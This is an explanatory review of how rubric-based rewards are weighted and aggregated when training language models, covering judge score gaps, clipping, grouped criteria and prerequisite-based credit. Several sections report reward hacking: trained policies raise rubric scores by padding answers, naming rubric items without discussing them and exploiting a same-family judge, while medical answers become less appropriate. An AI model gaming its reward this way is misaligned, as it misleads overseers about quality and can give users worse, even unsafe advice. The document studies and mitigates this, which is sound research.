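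Experts who write rubrics make similar choices. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the votes of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, higher weights tended to go to criteria that the panel considered less essential. But calling a criterion "essential" doesn't specify the swing (the change in performance being valued) here either, so the mismatch does not show whether the rubric writers or the simulated panel had the better weights.

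### How a judge's scores change the weights

Even if a rubric's weights are all correct, the judge can change their effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give continuous scores. For each criterion, the score is the log probability that the judge answers "yes" minus the log probability that it answers "no".

Let $Y_k$ be 1 if a response truly satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Write $a_k$ for the judge's average score when the response does not satisfy it, and $\Delta_k$ for the gap between that average and the average for responses that do. Every score then has the form

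$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_k$ averages zero among responses that satisfy the criterion and also among those that do not. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives the reward:

$$R = \sum_k w_k a_k + \sum_k (w_k\Delta_k)\,Y_k + \sum_k w_k\varepsilon_k.$$

The first sum is the same for all the responses in a group, so it cannot affect their ranking. Satisfying criterion $k$ adds $w_k\Delta_k$, so the gap $\Delta_k$ multiplies the nominal weight. Suppose a judge's average score for urgent advice is 0.7 when the criterion is satisfied and 0.3 when it isn't, while the averages for tone are 0.95 and 0.05. Nominal weights of 0.40 and 0.10 then become effective weights of 0.16 and 0.09, and their ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.8:1.

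Pass/fail verdicts also have a gap, which is the judge's pass rate for responses that satisfy the criterion minus its pass rate for responses that do not. The gap equals 1 only if the judge makes no errors.

Fan and colleagues measured these effects on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. They counted a response as better if it satisfied more criteria. For responses $i$ and $j$ that satisfy $S_i$ and $S_j$ of $K$ equally weighted criteria, the difference in reward is

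$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. The first term favours the better response as long as the average gap is positive. The second term is the imbalance, which helps if the better response satisfies the criteria with large gaps and hurts if its rival does. In this invented example, response $i$ satisfies criteria 2 and 3, and response $j$ satisfies only criterion 1.

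| Criterion | Score of $i$ | Score of $j$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Total | −5 | 5 | |

The first term is 5.6 and the imbalance is −8.9, so $j$ wins even though it satisfies fewer criteria. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.44% when it favored the worse one.

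One correction is to subtract $a_k$ from each score and divide by $\Delta_k$, which makes every gap equal to 1. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups in a fully correct order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%.

The correction fails partly because it divides the judge's errors by the gap along with the scores. If the errors are typically about 5 points, they are a sixth of a 30-point gap but half of a 10-point gap. Both criteria then count equally, but the second contributes three times as much noise. A small gap can mean that the judge barely distinguishes success from failure on that criterion, in which case it is useful that the raw sum gives the criterion little influence.

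Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute. Their method pools all the scores in a group of responses and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become limits, and any score outside them moves to the nearer one:

$$h_{ik}=\min\{c_+,\max\{c_-,D_{ik}\}\}.$$

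In the example, the limits are −5 and 5, so clipping reduces the scores on criterion 1 to −5 and 5. The totals become 5 for $i$ and −5 for $j$, which ranks the better response first. On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of fully correct groups with Mistral-7B from 75.30% to 77.22%, or eight more groups out of 417. Clipping had a larger effect in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.32 on WritingBench, a writing test, before training. It reached 45.83 when trained with raw scores as the reward and 52.24 with clipped scores, averaged over three runs.

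Clipping suits a dataset in which responses should be ranked by how many criteria they satisfy. It does not protect an essential criterion, because several minor ones can still outweigh it. The clipping limits depend on the group of responses, so adding a response can change the order of two others, as it can with local scaling.

Fan and colleagues also tested unequal weights, defining the correct order by a total that gave "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. Using those weights in the reward lowered the share of fully correct groups in four of ten combinations of judge and aggregation method, and left it unchanged in two. A rubric author who knows the right weights can therefore still get a worse ranking by using them in the reward.

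### Rubrics that leave conflicts open

Many rubrics don't specify how to resolve conflicts between their criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers about how to reach a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. If the two criteria met by the first answer have weights of 0.35 each and the two met by the second have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and the rubric gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

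Their test requires a verdict to hold under every set of weights that the rubric allows. Let $x_k$ be the first response's lead on criterion $k$, negative if it is behind, and let $\mathcal W$ be the set of admissible weightings. The rubric supports a win for the first response only if

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \sum_k w_k x_k>0.$$

The second response wins if the corresponding maximum is below zero. In all other cases, the rubric does not determine a winner. This rule applies the "necessary" preference of robust ordinal regression to a judge's verdict. If the chest-pain rubric allowed any weight on urgent advice from 0.40 to 0.45, and kept the other weights in their original proportions, it would not determine a winner between A and B.

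To see whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, with five pass/fail criteria. In the main test, the judges received a list showing which response was ahead on each criterion, so they did not have to read any responses. The judges were told to pick a winner only if it dominated and to defer whenever the criteria conflicted. The instructions also ruled out inferred weights, priorities and majority voting.

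Six models, running without extended reasoning, handled all 2,855 cases of dominance or equality correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked winners between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels of the two responses to find choices that did not depend on their order. All 577 of these choices favoured the response that was ahead on more criteria. This pattern matches a majority count, although the choices are not independent because several models judged the same pairs.

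With reasoning switched on, models committed only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the author left out. On 200 conflicting pairs of actual responses, each shown in both orders, the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol never picked a winner when given the explicit rule. Without any rule for conflicts, it picked one in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the premise behind its choice. These choices broke no instruction, since nobody had told the model to defer, but a reader cannot check weights that the judge does not state.

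A judge can also follow the rule correctly and still disagree with people because it scores the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues isolated this effect with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They applied the dominance rule to these human scores without any model. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three people's scores.

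Using a single other person's scores had a similar effect, so averaging does not explain the increase. Part of the increase may arise because people probably give criterion scores that fit their own overall preference. Even so, the same rule gives very different results depending on whose scores it uses, and better weights alone cannot remove the disagreement between scorers.

### What an author has to specify

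Each weight needs a stated swing from a failing answer to a passing one, so the rubric writer has to describe both answers for every item. The writer also has to say which gains on other items would make up for a failure. For the bicarbonate rubric, this means deciding whether any amount of correct working offsets an unsafe dose. Items on the same theme need a shared total, so that adding another check does not raise the theme's weight. The rubric writer also needs to check the scores on responses with known labels, to see how much the gaps between the judge's scores change the intended exchange rates between items.

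A rubric author who cannot justify exact weights can set bounds on them. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons on four criteria, one of which covers trust, ethics and safety. If every weight must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, any three criteria outweigh the fourth, because their weights total at least 0.60. These bounds raised the share of comparisons with a winner from 78.0% under dominance to 80.5%. The added verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts reached by dominance. Under wider bounds that let the safety criterion's weight reach 0.55, the other three criteria no longer decided a comparison when safety alone favored the other option.

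Comparisons between whole responses can supply the bounds instead. Pan and colleagues used up to four such comparisons from each of 80 MultiPref raters and found weights that fitted 78 of the raters. With the resulting bounds, they could decide 110 more cases than with dominance, but 16 of the 106 added verdicts they could check were wrong.

An evaluator can leave the remaining pairs undecided, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for every response. The reward designer therefore has to choose one set of weights, and the bounds show which comparisons depend on that choice.

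Some requirements cannot be expressed as weights. Pan and colleagues point out that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions between criteria need separate rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) classifies it as reward hacking when a policy learns to make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

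## What a model learns when its reward is a weighted sum

An analyst who uses a weighted sum scores a fixed set of options. If every answer in the set includes urgent advice, it does no harm that the rule would let a good tone compensate for omitting it. In training, the policy generates the options, so a trade-off that the rule allows can become the easiest way to earn reward, even if no answer used it at first.

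For a fixed set of responses, how the verdicts are combined often makes little difference. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Neither a hierarchy of criteria nor Shen and colleagues' weights, which count overlapping items less, consistently improved the results. This fits Dawes's finding that different weighted sums usually agree unless the predictors are negatively correlated. Training can create such a correlation if the policy gets better on easy criteria and worse on hard ones.

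### The easiest points first

Let $q_j$ be the probability that a response from the current policy meets criterion $j$. If the weights add up to 1, the expected reward and its derivative are

$$E[R]=\sum_j w_j q_j,\qquad \frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial q_j}=w_j.$$

The marginal reward for a criterion is its weight, regardless of how the policy performs on the other criteria, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A rise of 0.1 in the pass rate for tone adds the same amount to the average reward whether the policy always gives urgent advice or never does.

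Some pass rates are easier to raise than others. If $\theta$ is one of the model's parameters, then

$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial \theta}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial \theta}.$$

A criterion's influence on training is therefore its weight multiplied by how readily its pass rate responds to changes in the model. Adding a sympathetic sentence is easy for a language model, while recognising an emergency may be hard, so a criterion with a small weight can have more influence than one with a large weight.

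Now suppose that a group $G$ of criteria earns its combined weight $W_G$ only when a response meets all of them. If success on each criterion is independent of the others, then

$$E[R_G]=W_G\prod_{i\in G}q_i,\qquad \frac{\partial E[R_G]}{\partial q_j}=W_G\prod_{i\in G,\;i\ne j}q_i.$$

Improving on one criterion now raises the reward more when the policy does well on the rest of the group. If the policy never gives urgent advice, a better tone does not increase the reward. The marginal rewards for criteria $j$ and $k$ in the group have the ratio $q_k/q_j$, which is the exchange rate of a geometric mean with equal weights. The reward therefore rises most when the policy improves on the criterion it meets least often, and the criteria's separate weights no longer matter.

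In this invented example, urgent advice and tone form a group with a weight of 0.50.

| | Urgent advice | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the sum | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Current pass rate | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rise that a little training could achieve | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gain in reward under the sum | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |
| Gain in reward under the group | 0.0150 | 0.0125 |

Under the sum, improving tone earns more, although urgent advice has four times the weight. Under the group, improving urgent advice earns more.

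A response that meets every criterion gets full marks under both rules. If the criteria don't conflict and training goes on long enough, both rules could lead to the same answers. But the rules differ in what the policy learns first, which matters because training stops at some point. Easy points can also have side effects that no criterion measures. If every criterion rewards the presence of something, adding a paragraph can gain points but cannot lose any. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when a response clearly fails an essential criterion, so that additional criteria cannot make up for the failure.

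### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, tested a weighted-sum reward in practice. The researchers used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on medical questions from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Each question had about 30 criteria. A Doubao model marked each criterion pass or fail, and the reward was the weighted sum of these verdicts. Training ran for 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight responses per question. The researchers repeated the main runs three times with different random seeds.

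The models were tested on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The first measure, coverage, is the score on HealthBench's full rubrics. The second, appropriateness, is the score on 34 consensus criteria about matters such as emergency referrals, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Where physicians had also given verdicts, its agreement score was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

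Training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the smaller model's runs, appropriateness on 300 questions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

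The full text of one test question is "My baby has a fever." The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One concerns wordy emergency referrals, which could distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to ask for the facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely case.

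The size of the effect depends on which judge grades the answers. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the gain in coverage was larger (17.7 points) and the loss of appropriateness was smaller (8.2 points). On the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 27.5% of the physician criteria that both graded. On the trained models' answers, that share was 44% to 46%. Some of the apparent progress therefore probably came from learning what one family of judges accepts, which is a different problem from compensation.

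Other evidence supports the finding that appropriateness declined. With a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, the appropriateness score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Judges also compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

### What the reward favoured before training

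The researchers also checked the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's medical answers and measuring how each edit changed the reward, on a scale where full marks are 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its content | +1.1 |
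| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice from the answer barely lowered the reward. Naming one item raised the reward by about eight times as much, and even rewording changed it slightly more than the deletion did.

Compensation alone does not explain why the deletion lowered scores so little. With 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one that the answer had passed should lower its score by about 3.3 points. Many answers may already have failed the relevant criterion or repeated the advice elsewhere. The judge may also have kept awarding the point without the advice. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and tests for it by removing the required evidence from a response and checking whether the credit remains. If the judge still awards the point, raising the weight on the advice will not help.

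### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, with a failure clause listing what would make an answer fail. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies the whole description, and the group's weight is the sum of its original criteria's weights.

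One rubric concerns a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The group scores are still added, so points earned in one group can compensate for points lost in another. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. An answer that passes only on possible causes earns 118 points, more than the 115 for passing all three other groups.

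The study compared ProRubric with several other changes to the smaller model's medical training. The figures below are averages over three seeds, except those for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
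| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, one all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

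Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. Length alone therefore does not explain the fall in appropriateness, although the policy gained points by adding material.

The new weights also failed to help. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate items a weight of zero, and penalised needless tests. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights and no item fell into two categories, the new weights would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight. The other criteria could still have outweighed them, so the experiment tested a moderate change in exchange rates and does not show what a much larger one would do.

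A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. The strong penalty in the table (coefficient 0.04) preserved most of the model's appropriateness, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points because the policy changed little. With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28 while coverage fell below 29. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, more coverage than the weighted sum achieved at similar appropriateness.

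Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost. For the larger model, the same change recovered 11.4 points. Asking the judge for a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole list did about as well as ProRubric, or slightly better for the larger model. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single overall rating did better than the explicit sum, which they warn "can be brittle".

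The verdicts can change in these comparisons even though the criteria stay the same. When the judge gives one verdict on a group of items, it may interpret them differently or detect problems that it would miss when grading each item separately. The gain of 8.9 points is therefore stronger evidence for judging and rewarding criteria jointly than for the claim that the weighted sum itself caused the loss. A stricter test would keep the verdicts on individual items the same and change only the rule that combines them during training.

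The version with partial credit, which scored each group from 0 to 3, did as well as the all-or-nothing version, within the variation between seeds. Strict conjunction therefore does not seem to explain the improvement either, and the researchers don't claim that it is the better rule. In all the more successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

Grouping reduced the reward for superficial additions more than it increased the penalty for omissions. With the original criteria in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points. Under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points, and a needless test lowered it by 5.8. An all-or-nothing group can only penalise a deletion if the answer passed that group beforehand.

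Putting everything into one group also left GRPO with nothing to learn from in about two thirds of the sampled sets of eight responses, because all eight rewards were identical. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, for example, all eight fail 66% of the time. This may explain why coverage was lower than with several groups.

Every trained version in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, less than 40% of the loss. When Doubao-lite graded the responses instead, ProRubric with partial credit scored 78.7, slightly above the untrained model's 78.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's descriptions and graded the results, which could have inflated ProRubric's scores, but a version with descriptions by Doubao-lite scored within two points of the original on the same seed.

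Training on example answers instead of rewards raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each example came from RubricHub and had the highest rubric score of six candidate answers. The researchers conclude that the data causes harm only when it is used as an additive reward. The result shows that training on RubricHub questions need not make answers worse. It is weaker evidence about aggregation, because copying good answers differs from reinforcement learning in many other ways.

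### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained the smaller model on science, dialogue and writing. They compared the domains using 200 questions in each and four general criteria: whether a response deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns give the effect of two edits on the additive reward before training.

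| Domain | Untrained score | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The largest fall was in medicine, where the policy gains the most from just naming an item. Science criteria often require a derivation, so the policy gets no points for a mention alone. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 points for ProRubric's rewritten descriptions, so the wording of the criteria also mattered in science. The science rubrics were much shorter, at 7.5 criteria per question, so the study cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's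 form.

Writing is an exception to the pattern. Unrequested material raised the reward almost as much in writing as in medicine, yet training on a weighted sum improved the answers on the same four criteria. The researchers suggest that models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. An additive reward can therefore improve a model, and measuring what the reward favours before training is not enough to predict the result.

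For science, the two judge models disagreed about whether the answers got worse at all. They compared whole answers to 100 questions from each of the three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of the 300 pairs and the untrained model in three, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained model in 15. The trained model's answers were more complete but repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length. Whether the answers got worse depends on how much completeness should make up for repetition, and the comparison left that to the judges.

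Users sometimes want broad coverage. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards covering many points, the smaller model scored 62.9 after training on the weighted sum and 61.1 after training with ProRubric, a gap within the variation between seeds. Across seven benchmarks from all four domains, ProRubric's average was 1.3 points higher than the weighted sum's.

### What the rubric leaves out

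An earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues (May 2026), instead attributes much of the problem to failures that rubrics leave out. People who write rubrics can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but they cannot list every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. A policy can therefore raise its score while its answers get worse in ways the rubric does not penalize.

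Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another for each domain. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results, which let the researchers separate faults in the rubric from mistakes in applying it. Such mistakes were common in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel rejected about 39% of newly awarded points at the first check. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, and models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

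The stronger judge did not solve the problem. After medical training with it, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. In their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model had improved in some respects and worsened in others.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
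|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly reward including things, and training raised the share of points earned on items of this kind from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share earned on items about avoiding errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers almost tripled in length. As answers to the same question satisfied more of the inclusion items, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise. The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

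This is good evidence that a policy can win by the rubric and lose by an overall judgment, even when a strong judge applies the rubric. It does not establish the cause, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their rubric analysis correlational. They trained each version only once. All their runs used a weighted sum, so the runs cannot separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of adding up those included. They found a smaller decline on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but they tested the same trained models there, so that result doesn't show what training on more balanced rubrics would do.

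In the later study, regrouping the existing criteria recovered about a third of the loss in medicine. This suggests that missing criteria, the first explanation, are not the whole problem, because no grouping directly rewards a quality that none of the criteria mentions. However, a judge who reads several criteria together may also consider unmentioned qualities, especially when giving one overall rating, so the result could still fit the first explanation.

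The weighted sum does not seem to be the whole problem, because adding a criterion to it also improved results. The new criterion requires an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With it, appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping the original criteria, and coverage rose slightly. The new criterion's weight was the total weight of the old ones divided by the number of ProRubric groups, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. Giving a large share of the weight to one missing quality thus helped, although moderately reweighting the existing criteria had not.

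This test favours the new criterion, which closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. The criterion's verdicts were also often wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures recorded under it on the untrained model's answers and found 52% unwarranted. Still, the result supports filling gaps in rubrics, as *RubricArmor* does by repairing them before training. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, more than either change achieved alone, but the score was still 11 points below the untrained model's.

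## Rewards that limit compensation, and what they cost

Regrouping a rubric or filling its gaps recovered part of the quality lost by training on a weighted sum, but points earned in one part of the rubric could still make up for points lost in another. Four recent designs change how the reward combines the scores. They make low scores count more, withhold credit when a prerequisite fails, train on one class of criteria at a time, or shift weight towards criteria the policy has not yet met. All four still use a sum at some step. Stricter rules, such as a veto, have mostly done worse than a plain sum in training experiments, with one important exception.

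### Making low scores count more

Economists often assume that the first units of a good matter most, since a loaf of bread is worth more to someone who is starving than to someone with a full larder. In the extreme version, known as the Inada conditions, an extra unit has unlimited value at zero and almost none once a person has plenty. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied this idea to rewards. Let $r$ be a reward model's score for one quality, with zero as the lowest satisfactory level. With the settings that worked best in their tests, the transformed score is

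$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r>0,\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Decision analysts would call $T$ a value function. Adding the transformed score to the others gives an additive model with diminishing returns, like the square-root model that ranked a balanced option first.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. In the plain sum, one unit of helpfulness always offsets the loss of one unit of harmlessness. After the transformation, the amount of helpfulness needed to offset a small loss of harmlessness depends on the harmlessness score. It is 2 units per unit lost if the score is below zero, 0.5 if the score is 1, and 0.25 if it is 3.

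Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.5 and 1. The first wins 3 to 2.5 under the plain sum, but the second wins 2.19 to 1 after the transformation. If the first response scored 7 for helpfulness, it would win even after the transformation, 3 to 2.19. The function is a straight line below zero, so it lacks the unlimited penalty of the Inada conditions. Enough helpfulness can therefore still make up for any amount of harm.

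A larger Gemma model compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, it chose the new model's answers 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

The steeper slope below zero mattered most. Without it, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness fell sharply, because the model often avoided answering. Removing the logarithm above zero changed little. The comparison model weighted the two rewards equally, so the result does not show whether a larger fixed weight on harmlessness would have worked as well. The transformation needs graded scores, because on a pass/fail criterion it only changes the weight.

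### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

The value of a reassuring tone depends on whether the answer includes urgent advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, handle such cases with a graph, drawn once for each rubric, that links each criterion to the ones it depends on. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites score badly. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

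$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big[\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big],$$

where the product covers the prerequisites $j$ of criterion $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances, such as a penalty for omitting a disclaimer, which makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

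The next table applies this formula to the chest-pain answers, with urgent advice as a strong prerequisite.

| Answer | Plain sum | Only tone depends on urgent advice | All other criteria depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.605 | 0.533 | 0.198 |
| B | 0.560 | 0.554 | 0.522 |
| C | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.468 |

A single link moves A from first place to last. The Choquet integral can represent similar interactions, but it needs a weight for every set of criteria. For the average HealthBench rubric in this study, which had 11.5 criteria, that would mean thousands of weights, compared with 10.9 links. GEAR limits compensation only along the links, so an answer can still make up for missing advice with points on any criterion not linked to it.

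Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only the aggregation rule. They compared the plain sum, GEAR and "hard gating", which uses GEAR's graph but removes all credit for a criterion when a prerequisite fails. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law was 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. Llama-3.1-8B's averages were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9.

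The gains depended on having the right links. With the same number of links placed at random, the HealthBench score was 55.8, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 62.9 for GEAR. But the researchers got more than half of the improvement while keeping the sum, by writing the dependencies into the wording of the criteria. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

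Hard gating also removed credit that responses deserved. The researchers had people label 300 cases of dependence between criteria. When a response met the prerequisite, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit earned on the dependent criterion, while GEAR kept 65%. GEAR still gave only about an eighth as much undeserved credit as the plain sum. Making GEAR's reductions stricter than the default lowered undeserved credit further, but also lowered the benchmark scores.

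### One class of criteria at a time

Another way to stop easy criteria from hiding failures on hard ones is to leave the easy ones out of the reward for a while. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sort HealthBench criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Their method, ARL-RR, uses one class in each pass through the training data. If $C_m$ is the active class and $c_k$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$, the reward is

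$$r_m=\frac{\sum_{k\in C_m}w_k\,c_k}{\sum_{k\in C_m}w_k}.$$

While accuracy is the active class, good communication cannot make up for a false claim, but once communication becomes active, the policy can lose accuracy without penalty. Like a lexicographic rule, the method considers one thing at a time, but a lexicographic rule never gives up a gain on a more important criterion for a gain on a less important one. Criteria within each class still compensate for one another.

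Lan and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, tested them on another 1,000, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Alternating raised the final score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest (14 billion). The two models in between gained 0.026 and 0.011.

Their explanation is that averaging several imperfectly correlated scores makes rewards vary less within a group of responses, so good responses are harder to tell from mediocre ones. When an untrained model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the variance of the overall reward was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the five classes.

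This explanation is incomplete, because the version of GRPO they describe divides by the spread. The advantage of response $i$, which determines how strongly training favours it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Halving every reward leaves every advantage unchanged. Alternating between classes of criteria may help because it changes which responses rank highest, or because it changes how much each class counts. In a version that searched for the best order of classes, each class was active in 3 of the 15 stages, so a class with 40% of a rubric's points would get the same training time as a class with 10%. The baseline was a sum using the rubric's own weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of alternating from the effect of treating the classes equally.

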